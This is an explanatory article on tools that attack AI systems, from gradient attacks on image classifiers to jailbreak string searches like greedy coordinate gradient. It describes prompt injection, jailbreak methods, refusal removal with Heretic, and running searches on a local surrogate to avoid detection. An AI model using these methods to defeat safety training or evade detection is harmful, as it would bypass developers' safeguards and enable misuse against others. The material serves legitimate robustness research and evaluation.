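# Attack tools against AI systems: how adversarial-example and jailbreak toolkits are built, shared and countered

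## What the tools attack and the search they have in common

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit what an AI system has learned from data, and of the defences against them. The attacker supplies an input for which the learned behaviour is wrong, even though the software runs as written, so the attack does not need the kind of coding mistake a conventional hacker looks for. Attack tools automate the search for such inputs. A newer group of programs instead edits the model itself until it stops refusing requests.

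### Three kinds of hostile input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Most of the research concerns images, but audio can be altered in the same way. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, cites an attack on speech recognition in which researchers produced a recording that was very similar to an existing one but that the software transcribed as any text they chose.

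A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a developer has trained a chatbot never to use the word "purple", a user who finds a phrasing that makes it say the word has jailbroken it.

Prompt injection means instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or email, that turn it against its user's wishes. A bread recipe might carry a line in white type on a white background telling any AI assistant that summarises the page to answer in rhyme, which the user never asked for. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel. NIST also uses the term "direct" prompt injection for cases where the user is the attacker, but in the narrower sense an outsider plants the text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks,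 in which the attacker overrides the model designer's wishes, from prompt injections, in which the attacker overrides the user's.

These are all attacks on AI, as distinct from attacks that only use it. A fraudster who has a chatbot write a phishing email is using AI to attack whoever opens the email. If the chatbot refuses and the fraudster jailbreaks it, the fraudster is attacking AI as well. NIST calls the aim of such a jailbreak "misuse enablement". The jailbreak targets the model, but the resulting harm falls on someone else. Using one language model to break another is also an attack on AI, because the target is a model.

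### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text gathered largely from the internet, and it picks up harmful material in the process. Developers add refusals afterwards, most simply by training the model on examples. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary pairs of instruction and answer and 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a safe refusal. The two larger models then refused more than 90 percent of harmful prompts, but also more than 20 percent of innocent prompts that only look harmful, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. The model represents the two kinds of prompt similarly, so training it to refuse one makes it more likely to refuse the other.

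In other methods, the developer lets the model write its own answers and rewards the better ones. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes one such method, used for GPT-5 in 2025. Earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the prompt. The newer training penalises answers that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for worse breaches, and rewards the remaining answers for being helpful.

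Safety training does not reliably remove a model's ability to produce what it is trained to refuse. Refusals are most reliable on prompts that resemble the training examples. A prompt in an unusual encoding or a rare language can fall outside what the training covered and still be intelligible to the model. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the first word of a reply largely determines whether the rest will be a refusal, which helps explain why many attacks aim only to produce an agreeable opening. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training refusals on three open models. They found that no single method produced refusals that were spread widely through the network, left general ability intact and could still be corrected by small edits. They warn against treating current methods as a reliable defence.

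Many developers add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs for forbidden content. The classifier is a learned model too, so an attacker can search for inputs that fool it.

### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and can compute gradients. A gradient measures how the output would shift if each part of the input changed a little, so the attacker can see which changes are worth trying. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further by whether the service returns the probabilities behind an answer or only the finished text. With the probabilities, an attacker can tell when a failed attempt came close.

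An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Whoever downloads it has white-box access and can also carry out refusal removal, which means changing the model so that it no longer declines requests. An attacker can also use it as a surrogate model, attacking it in place of a target that is available only through a company's interface. Transfer occurs when an attack made on one model works against another. It is not guaranteed, and NIST cites research in which it depended on how vulnerable the target was to begin with and how complex the surrogate was. But it happens often enough that NIST considers open-weight models a feasible route to attacking closed ones.

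### Propose, score, select, update

Most tools that search for a hostile input run the same loop, which Nasr and colleagues describe in four steps. The program proposes candidate inputs, scores each one by how the target responds, selects the most promising, and uses the scores to update the search. It repeats these steps until an input works or the budget runs out.

The forbidden word "purple" comes from *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024). Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan wanted a rule simple enough that nobody could dispute what counted as breaking it. They took three chat models of about seven billion parameters and trained them on questions that invite the word, rewarding answers that avoided it. When asked what colour red and blue make, one trained model replied that it was a colour intermediate between the two. All three models avoided the word on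 all 285 test questions, compared with 11 to 15 percent of them before training.

The researchers then used their white-box access to search among strings of text to add to the end of a question.

1. Propose: start from an arbitrary string and use the gradient to pick out single-token replacements that look useful (a token is a word or a piece of one).
2. Score: for each altered string, measure how probable the model makes a reply that begins with "Purple".
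3. Select: keep the string that raises this probability most.
4. Update: compute fresh gradients from the new string and repeat.

The strings it found usually look like gibberish to a person. With one of them attached, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5 percent of the time. The training made the search harder but did not stop it. Before the training, attacking one of the models took a 20-token string and 100 steps. Afterwards, it took at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps.

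Kim and colleagues next trained the models on ten of the strings. The trained models resisted new strings from the original search every time. The researchers then ran the search again on the newly trained models, and the share of questions on which they avoided the word fell to between 0 and 9 percent. For one of the three models, the search succeeded only after the researchers dropped the usual chat formatting during the search. This second search is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or tuned against a particular defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved success rates above 90 percent against the majority.

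Different tools carry out the same four steps in different ways. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), a language model proposes attacks over a conversation of several turns, and a second model grades each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how far it breaks the rules. For the update, the program keeps a running record of how the target has refused and which tactics are used up. If the attempt fails, the program goes back to an earlier turn and restarts from there. The attacking model usually stays fixed throughout, but *Red-TTT* (2026) retrains part of it between rounds on the scores it has just received. Human attackers also follow these steps. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 entrants, who collectively broke every system in a selected set of defended systems, compared with 69 percent for an automated search.

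Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known method for finding strings, uses 256,000 queries to produce a 20-token string (500 steps of 512 queries each). That many near-identical requests would stand out if sent to a company's service. Stateful detection tries to spot attacks from this kind of pattern across many requests instead of from a single request. An attacker can avoid it by running the search locally on a surrogate and sending the company only the finished string.

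### Counting successes

The judge is the program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. A text search is enough to check for "purple". For questions such as whether a reply gives real help with a crime, researchers use either a dedicated classifier or a general chat model with grading instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that a dedicated classifier caught 97 percent of the true successes, though about one in six of the replies it flagged was a false alarm. Three chat models caught between 6 and 65 percent.

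The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of goals, on which the judge finds that an attack succeeded. A reported rate means little unless the reader knows whether it counts attempts or goals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries at each goal and the other had one. If a single try works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that gets through 1 percent of the time has about a 98 percent chance of getting through at least once in 392 tries, so the winning method may have won only because it had more tries.

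### Tools that do not search

Some tools send a fixed list of prompts collected from earlier attacks and count how many work. They are quick and easy to repeat, which suits a developer checking whether last month's fix still holds, but they are a poor measure of how a model would fare against a determined attacker. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, failed in 2 percent of cases against the stored attacks in a standard test, and in 96 percent when Nasr and colleagues searched for new ones. The comparison is uneven because a search gets many more tries than a fixed list, but a real attacker can also try many times.

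Refusal removal falls outside the loop for a different reason, since it changes the model instead of the input. The two approaches can still be combined. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), researchers used Heretic, an open-source refusal-removal program, to collect answers to harmful requests. They trained a copy of their target model on those answers to weaken its refusals, then used the copy to help find jailbreaks for the original.

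### Who uses them

Nearly all of this software is dual-use, serving both defenders testing a system and attackers breaking it. This is hard to avoid because the convincing way to show that a system has a vulnerability is to produce an input that exploits it, and that input is a working attack. *SecPO* (2026) describes one model proposing injections while another rates them from 1 to 10 and suggests improvements, to train a target to resist them. Without the training step, the same setup is an attack tool. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recommended a library of attacks to people who wanted to work on defences.

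Academic researchers write much of the attack software. Model developers run it on their own products before release, and security firms run it for clients. Hobbyists use it because they enjoy the puzzle or want a model that never refuses a request. Criminals use it to get forbidden output or something to sell. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, accept that others could misuse their method. They published it because they thought withholding it was more dangerous, since developers would keep deploying defences that only look sound. This argument is strongest for a hosted model, which its owner can patch, and weaker for an open-weight model, because copies that people have already downloaded cannot be recalled.

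Attack tools have changed with the models they target. Attack libraries for neural networks spread from 2016, when *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri et al., 2016) first documented CleverHans. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) listed several, including one billed as "Metasploit for machine learning" after a well-known hacking toolkit. GCG appeared in 2023, as did garak, a scanner that probes language models for weaknesses. In 2025, Heretic made it possible to remove a model's refusals with a single command. *Claudini* (2026) describes coding agents that were given more than 30 published attack methods and told to improve on them. The agents wrote new algorithms that outperformed all the published methods.

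## Libraries that compute adversarial examples

The earliest of these tools are programming libraries that alter the inputs to classifiers, mostly image classifiers. A user gives the library a trained model and some images that the model labels correctly, and the library returns altered copies that the model mislabels. Many of the attacks build on a one-line calculation.

### One step along the gradient

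Training changes a classifier's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. An attacker with white-box access can keep the weights fixed and change the input to raise the loss instead. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, which they named the fast gradient sign method:

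x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

- x is the original input as a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel), and x′ is the altered input.
- y is the correct label, θ stands for the model's weights, and J is the loss.
- ∇ₓJ is the gradient: for each number in the input, how fast the loss would rise if that number rose.
- sign keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1.
- ε is the size of the change to each number.

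A toy model has three input features with the weights (2, −1, 0.5). It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For the input (0.2, 0.4, 0.2), the score is 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.1, so the output is "cat". The loss rises as this score falls, so the attacker lowers the features that have positive weights and raises the one that has a negative weight. Changing each feature by ε = 0.05 gives the input (0.15, 0.45, 0.15) and the score 0.3 − 0.45 + 0.075 = −0.075, so the output becomes "dog". The score moved by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.175, although each feature changed by only 0.05.

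The formula uses the sign because the only limit is on how far each feature may move. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains that the sign makes the change as large as that limit allows. In the toy model, the third feature matters a quarter as much as the first, but the attacker can move it the full distance without having to move the others less. For a linear model like this one, no other change within the limit lowers the score further.

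Goodfellow and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why such small changes can fool a model. If an input has n features and the weights have an average size of m, the score moves by ε × m × n, so the shift grows with the number of features even if the change to each one stays the same. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. With weights of the same average size as in the toy model, changing each number by 0.00005 would move the score by about 0.18. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because the increases and decreases it causes in the score mostly cancel.

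"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a maximum change per pixel (ε) of 0.25. A linear model that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6 percent error rate got 99 percent of the altered images wrong. A neural network got 89.4 percent of altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in those wrong answers. People can still read the altered digits because the originals are nearly pure black and white. On a photograph of a panda, ε = 0.007 was enough to change a large network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

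The attack above succeeds with any wrong label. To get a particular wrong label t, the program computes the loss for t and changes the input to reduce it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this targeted version as one step of gradient descent towards t.

### Many small steps

A neural network's gradient changes as the input moves, so one long step in the direction that looked best at the start may miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes short steps and computes the gradient afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as:

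x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)))

Here t counts the steps, α is the length of one step and L is the loss. The projection Π moves any feature that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. In the toy model, with α = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, the score falls from 0.1 to 0.03 and then to −0.04. A third full step would bring each feature's total movement to 0.06, so the projection reduces it to 0.05 and the score stops at −0.075. PGD ends at the same point as the single-step attack because a linear model's gradient never changes, but on a neural network the two attacks can end at different points.

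PGD can also get stuck, so Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points inside the permitted region for each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated points but with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

They also used the attack as a defence. In adversarial training, the program attacks each training example with PGD and then updates the model's weights to label the altered version correctly. Their best model for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, still labelled 46 percent of images correctly under their strongest attack. That accuracy is modest, but later attacks have reduced it less than they have for most other defences. When other researchers attacked an adversarially trained model from the same group three years later, its accuracy fell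 only from the reported 47 percent to 44 percent.

### The smallest change that works

The single-step attack and PGD both work within a fixed limit on the size of the change. A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. In the toy model, the score must move by just over 0.1, so moving every feature by about 0.029 (0.1 ÷ 3.5) is enough.

The answer depends on how the attacker measures distance. That figure uses the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single feature. Under the ℓ2 norm, or ordinary straight-line distance, the most efficient attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and the smallest distance is 0.1 ÷ √(2² + 1² + 0.5²), or about 0.044. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all the features, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many features changed.

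DeepFool, one of the attacks in the CleverHans library, applies this calculation to neural networks. It treats the network as linear around the current input and moves to the nearest boundary between labels, then repeats because the network is not actually linear. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the distance plus a constant c times a penalty for failing to fool the model, and tries different values of c to find a good one. Papernot and colleagues describe it as powerful but often much slower than other attacks. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduced a faster method that sets the direction and size of the change separately. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks from several libraries and ranked the 2018 method first for the ℓ2 norm on both of its datasets.

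A fixed-limit attack measures how many inputs fail within a certain ε, and the result can change sharply with the choice of ε. For example, the toy input survives at 0.02 but fails at 0.03. A minimum-distance attack estimates how much each input can change before it fails.

### A fixed set of attacks

Whoever runs PGD must choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a poor choice makes a model look harder to fool than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as fooled on an input if any of them succeeds.

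Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They begin with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints, the program halves the step and restarts from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-distance method. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

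The two PGD versions differ in their loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. A defence can cause this, even by accident, for example by multiplying all of the model's raw label scores by 100, which changes none of its answers.

Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides the gap between the scores of the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 10, 6 and 2, the ratio is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. Scores of 1,000, 600 and 200 give the same ratio, so inflating the scores no longer hides the direction the attack should follow. Against one published CIFAR-10 defence, the attack left the model with 80 percent accuracy when it used cross-entropy and 41 percent when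 it used the new loss.

AutoAttack was run on 49 published models without being adapted to any of them. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The accuracy of one model that recognizes handwritten digits fell from a reported 64 percent to zero.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence. It cannot adapt to unusual defences, so testing a model that rejects suspicious inputs or adds its own random noise may require an adaptive attack instead.

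### Attacks without the gradients

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) sorts black-box attacks on image classifiers into score attacks (which use the probability of each label), label-only attacks and transfer attacks.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a score attack that starts by adding vertical stripes to the image, each one pixel wide and at the full permitted strength. The program then recolours a randomly placed square, gets new scores from the model, and keeps the square only if the correct label's lead has shrunk. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Squares work well because many image networks process a picture through small square windows, and a square patch completely changes more of those windows than a long, thin one does.

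The researchers counted the queries each attack needed on three undefended models. The images came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Score attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Square Attack | 197 | 73 | 31 |
| SignHunter | 471 | 129 | 95 |
| Bandits | 957 | 727 | 394 |

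These are averages over successful attacks, with a limit of 10,000 queries. A few difficult images raise the average, so the typical image takes fewer queries. Half of the successful attacks on ResNet-50 took 11 or fewer. On VGG-16 the median was one, so the opening stripes alone were usually enough. A defence that looks for runs of similar queries would have few queries to compare.

Attacks that don't use gradients can outperform attacks that do. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box methods, reports that Square Attack did about as well as PGD on two standard datasets. On one digit model with misleading gradients, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that PGD with 100 random restarts left the model 36 percent accurate, while a single run of Square Attack left it 2.4 percent accurate. An attacker who knows less about the model should not normally do better, so such a result suggests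 that the gradient attack has failed and the model is weaker than it looks.

A label-only attack cannot detect small improvements, because the model's answer stays the same until the label flips. The attacker therefore usually starts with an image that the model already labels wrongly, such as a picture of something else, and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. A search that halves the remaining distance with each query can locate the boundary between the two labels to within a thousandth of the starting distance in ten queries. This finds only one point on the boundary, and the attacker must then work out which way the boundary slopes. An attack that tried 100 random nudges at each of 20 such points would use 2,000 queries on the nudges and 200 on finding the points. This is why label-only attacks generally need more queries than score attacks. The best label-only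 attack that Zheng and colleagues tested reduces the number of queries by using a surrogate model to help estimate the slope.

The useful measure of a transfer attack is how often the finished image fools the target model. Zheng and colleagues tried 98 pairings of transfer methods. The best pair fooled the target models 78.5 percent of the time on average, counting any wrong label as a success. This pair combined several surrogates with a method that distorts the image in many ways during the search, so that the result depends less on any one model. Adversarial training makes transfer harder. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model kept 64 percent accuracy against transferred examples, compared with 46 percent against white-box attacks.

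An attacker can also combine the approaches by using a surrogate's gradients to choose promising changes and querying the target only to check them. The strongest score attacks in *BlackboxBench* work this way, so an attacker who can download a similar model needs fewer queries to the target.

### What the libraries add

Before shared libraries, a researcher who wanted to compare two attacks often had to write both. CleverHans gave attacks a common interface, in which each takes a model and an input and returns an adversarial example. A small piece of code around the model, called a model wrapper, presents any network to the attacks in the same way. To try another attack, the user mostly changes its name and settings. Papernot and colleagues document version 2.1.0, which includes 11 attacks and code for adversarial training.

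The other image libraries are designed similarly but support different software. Foolbox has one version of each attack, which runs on several machine-learning packages through a layer that translates between them. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which began at IBM, has separate versions for several packages. It also covers attacks that corrupt training data or copy a model. Torchattacks works only with PyTorch, the package most researchers use, which keeps it simple.

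Text needs a different kind of search, because nobody can add 0.05 to a word. A program has to replace whole words or characters and keep the sentence readable. TextAttack builds each attack from four parts that a user can swap:

- a goal, such as making a review classifier change its answer from positive to negative
- rules about which changes are allowed, such as keeping the meaning similar
- a way of making changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym
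- a search method that decides which changes to try

The search method matters because the number of possible edits grows quickly. A 20-word review with 50 substitutes for each word has 1,000 versions with one word changed and 475,000 with two. A common shortcut is to delete each word in turn and see which deletion changes the score most, which takes 20 queries. The program then tries substitutes for the most important words first.

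Microsoft's Counterfit runs attacks from other libraries, including ART and TextAttack, through a single command-line interface, and adds few of its own. It is meant for professional security testers who may not want to write machine-learning code.

The same methods work on other kinds of data if the changes preserve the data's function. Altered malware, for example, must still run. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) tested an attack on an Android malware detector that could only add components to an app, so that the app kept working. The detector was linear, like the toy model above, so its weights showed directly which additions would help. The detector still classified 58 percent of the samples correctly when the attack could add up to five components, but none when it could add up to 25.

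An old library can keep running long after its developers stop repairing it. Cinà and colleagues could still run CleverHans, Foolbox, ART and Torchattacks for their 2024 comparison, but some attacks in Foolbox and Torchattacks crashed on certain inputs. Release notes are a better guide than a successful run to whether anyone is fixing such faults. The CleverHans developers raise the first part of the version number if a repair changes any published test result, so results from versions 2.0 and 2.1 are comparable, but results from versions 2 and 3 may not be.

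### How far the code can be trusted

Researchers usually report a defence's strength as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly after an attack. This measure counts every failed attack in the defence's favour, whatever the reason for the failure. If a bug makes the attack return every image unchanged, robust accuracy equals the model's ordinary accuracy and the defence looks perfect. Robust accuracy against the best possible attack is therefore never higher than the measured figure and may be much lower.

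One reason Papernot and colleagues gave for sharing code was that, if every researcher writes a private version of an attack, a model may do well either because it is strong or because the attack was badly written. They expected a standard version to make clear which was true. It does make results easier to compare, but an error in the standard version affects everyone who uses it.

Pintor and colleagues found an error in the PGD code of four of the most widely used libraries: CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. PGD moves the input through a series of points, any of which may fool the model. If the steps are too long or the gradients are erratic, the input can cross into a wrong label and come back out. The code returned only the last point, so when an earlier point had fooled the model but the last one did not, the test counted the input as one that the model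 had withstood.

How much this error matters depends on the model. One defence makes gradients erratic by keeping only the strongest signals in each layer. Its original test gave a robust accuracy of 67 percent, but on 23 percent of the images the attack had succeeded along the way and discarded the result. Counting those successes would have lowered the figure to about 44 percent. In a test of a Windows malware detector, the attack discarded successful results on 12 percent of the files. On a model whose loss rises smoothly, the last point is usually also the best, so the error may make no difference.

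The simple repair is to record the best point and return it. The old tests also needed other repairs. Pintor and colleagues repeated the evaluations of seven published defences on 100 inputs each, looked for signs that the attack had gone wrong, and fixed the problems they found. Six of the results are below.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, original test | After repairs | What had gone wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---|
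| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Very confident outputs made the gradients unusable |
| Keeping only the strongest signals | 67% | 9% | Erratic gradients, discarded successes, too few steps |
| Random changes to the image | 32% | 0% | Erratic gradients, discarded successes, too few steps |
| Several deliberately different networks | 48% | 0% | Only 10 steps |
| A detector of altered images | 77% | 1% | Steps too small and too few |
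| A network with a "reject" answer | 75% | 3% | Attack stalled or got stuck in the "reject" answer |

Some of these problems come from the defence and others from the person running the test. The 10-step attack on the group of networks only needed more steps, and it cut their accuracy to zero once the researchers allowed 100. The first defence in the table, by contrast, trains the model to be extremely confident and disables the ordinary loss. A researcher could run a library's PGD correctly on that model, see it fail, and wrongly conclude that the defence works.

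AutoAttack's two versions of PGD would have caught some of these cases but not all. Both reduced the robust accuracy of the group of networks to zero. Against the detector of altered images, one left robust accuracy at 3 percent and the other at 68 percent.

*AttackBench* evaluates the attack code itself. Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations from six libraries and the original researchers, and allowed each one 2,000 passes through the model per image. For every image, they recorded the smallest successful change any attack found. An implementation's optimality score measures how close it comes to these best results across all sizes of change. A score of 100 percent means it always found the smallest known change.

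Under the ℓ1 norm, one self-adjusting version of PGD scored 90.9 percent on CIFAR-10 in its original code but 26 percent in ART, because ART by default starts the attack from five random points instead of one. The attack works within a fixed limit, so the benchmark has to run it repeatedly at different limits to find the smallest successful change. With five starts per run, the attack used up the allowance before it had tried the smaller limits. The discarded-success error cannot explain the gap, because *AttackBench* itself records the best point, whatever the library returns.

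Despite its low score, ART's version fooled the models on 98.8 percent of images when the change could be any size, but the changes it found were larger than necessary. Extra starts could help a user who tests at one fixed limit and has plenty of computing time. But someone who keeps the defaults, tightly limits computation and takes the result as a measure of the model risks misjudging it.

The original code is not always the safest choice either. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, the original code, which used cross-entropy loss, scored 39 percent. Another library's version of the same attack, which used Croce and Hein's scale-proof loss by default, scored 97 percent. Documentation can also contain errors. The CleverHans report omits the sign function from its formula for the fast gradient sign method, so a programmer who copied it would get a different attack.

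These errors matter beyond academic rankings. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point out that the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, so companies will need tests to show that they comply. A company that uses weak attack code could pass such a test with a model that a better attack would easily fool, and a real attacker does not have to use the same library or its default settings.

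## Searching for jailbreak strings, and agents that improve the search

An attacker can change an image in small steps that follow the gradient, but cannot do this with a chatbot's text input. A language model reads tokens from a fixed list, and there are no values between one token and another. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) puts a typical vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens, so an attacker who can add 25 tokens to a prompt has 100,000²⁵ (10¹²⁵) strings to choose from. Nasr and colleagues add that altering a word or two can sharply change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

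Before 2023, automated searches rarely worked on chat models with safety training, and people wrote most jailbreaks by hand. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) was the first search to break these models reliably. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which was built mostly from existing techniques.

### How greedy coordinate gradient works

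Like the search for "Purple" strings described earlier, GCG looks for a string to add to a request so that the reply begins in a chosen way. The chosen opening is normally a sentence that accepts the forbidden request and repeats it. GCG scores each string by the token-forcing loss:

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

- x is everything the model reads, including the added string.
- t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the chosen opening.
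- p is the probability the model gives to each of these tokens after the ones before it.

If the opening has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the whole opening is 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to write the opening.

Zou and colleagues forced a whole opening sentence rather than a complete harmful answer or only the first word. Forcing a complete answer would tie the string to one wording, when the model might be more likely to produce a different one. Forcing only the first word is too loose, because a string that changes the subject and asks for a joke also makes "Sure" a likely first word.

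The gradient still helps, although tokens cannot move in small steps. The program represents each position in the string as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary: 1 for the token in use and 0 for the rest. It then computes how the loss would change if each entry rose slightly, which gives a rough estimate for every possible replacement at once. The estimates are rough because a real replacement moves an entry all the way from 0 to 1. For three candidate tokens, the gradient might predict changes in the loss of −3, −2 and −1, while the true changes are +0.4, −0.9 and −0.1. A program that trusted the gradient would pick the first token and make the string worse. GCG uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, then measures the true loss:

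1. For each of the 20 positions in the string, list the 256 replacements with the best estimates. This gives 5,120 candidates.
2. Draw 512 of them at random. Each one produces a copy of the string with a single token changed.
3. Run the model on all 512 copies and measure the loss of each.
4. Keep the copy with the lowest loss and start again.

Over 500 steps, this adds up to the 256,000 evaluations mentioned earlier. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best of the 512 copies at each step without looking ahead. It does so even when all of them are worse than the current string.

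Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. Both methods ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step. The figures below show the share of goals each method reached.

| Goal | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Force an exact harmful sentence | Vicuna-7B | 25% | 88% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 3% | 57% |
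| Get a harmful request answered, with a separate string for each | Vicuna-7B | 95% | 99% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 45% | 56% |
| Get new requests answered, with one shared string | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 35% | 84% |

Vicuna is so easy to jailbreak that either method works for ordinary requests. Their results differ on Llama-2 and when the target output is an exact sentence, almost entirely because one method lets the search choose among all positions in the string.

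To make the shared string, the program added up the gradients and losses for 25 requests. It began with one request and added another only when the string worked on all the earlier ones. On Llama-2, the shared string worked on 84 of 100 new requests, while separate searches for individual requests succeeded only 56 percent of the time. This may be because a string that works on many requests cannot depend on a quirk of one.

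Attacks with white-box access can still fail, especially when the search runs for fewer steps. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, ran GCG for 150 steps on 50 harmful requests from each of two test sets. GCG succeeded on 28 percent of requests in both sets against a model based on Llama-3-8B. Against one based on Llama-2-7B, it succeeded on 44 percent in one set and 54 percent in the other.

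### What the successors change

*Claudini* collected 33 methods for this kind of search, published between 2019 and 2026. Twenty-one swap whole tokens as GCG does, eight search over mixtures of tokens, and four use no gradients.

Many of the token-swapping methods are designed to make each step more efficient. Probe Sampling uses a small model to discard weak candidates before the target model scores the rest. MAC averages the gradient over recent steps to reduce the effect of a single misleading gradient, and MC-GCG can change several tokens at once. *Faster-GCG* (2024) is designed to reach the same result with fewer candidates.

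The mixture methods make small steps possible again by letting a position hold a blend of tokens, such as 70 percent of one and 30 percent of another. The program adjusts the proportions with the same kind of gradient step that PGD takes on an image. Each step affects every position, but the string may be unchanged once the program converts the mixture back into real tokens. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with GCG, which alters only one token per step but always yields a different string.

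Other researchers keep the search method but change how they score candidate strings. A model can begin with the chosen opening and then refuse anyway, so the REINFORCE attacks score replies that the model produces. Each step of the mixture version takes 33 times as much compute. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) gives more weight to the hardest cases, because the average loss can look good while those cases still fail. It also explores more strings instead of improving a few for longer, because a greedy search can commit early to a poor region.

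A search can also start from a string found by an earlier search instead of an arbitrary one, as in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models* (2024). *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) applies the idea to a model trained to resist prompt injection. It attacks versions of the model saved during that training, one after another, and starts each search from the string that worked on the previous version. On 20 test cases, a gradient-free search never succeeded when it attacked the finished model directly, but it succeeded on 80 percent when it worked through the saved versions. Outside attackers rarely have those versions, so the method is mainly useful to developers, who can check whether a string exists that an ordinary search would miss.

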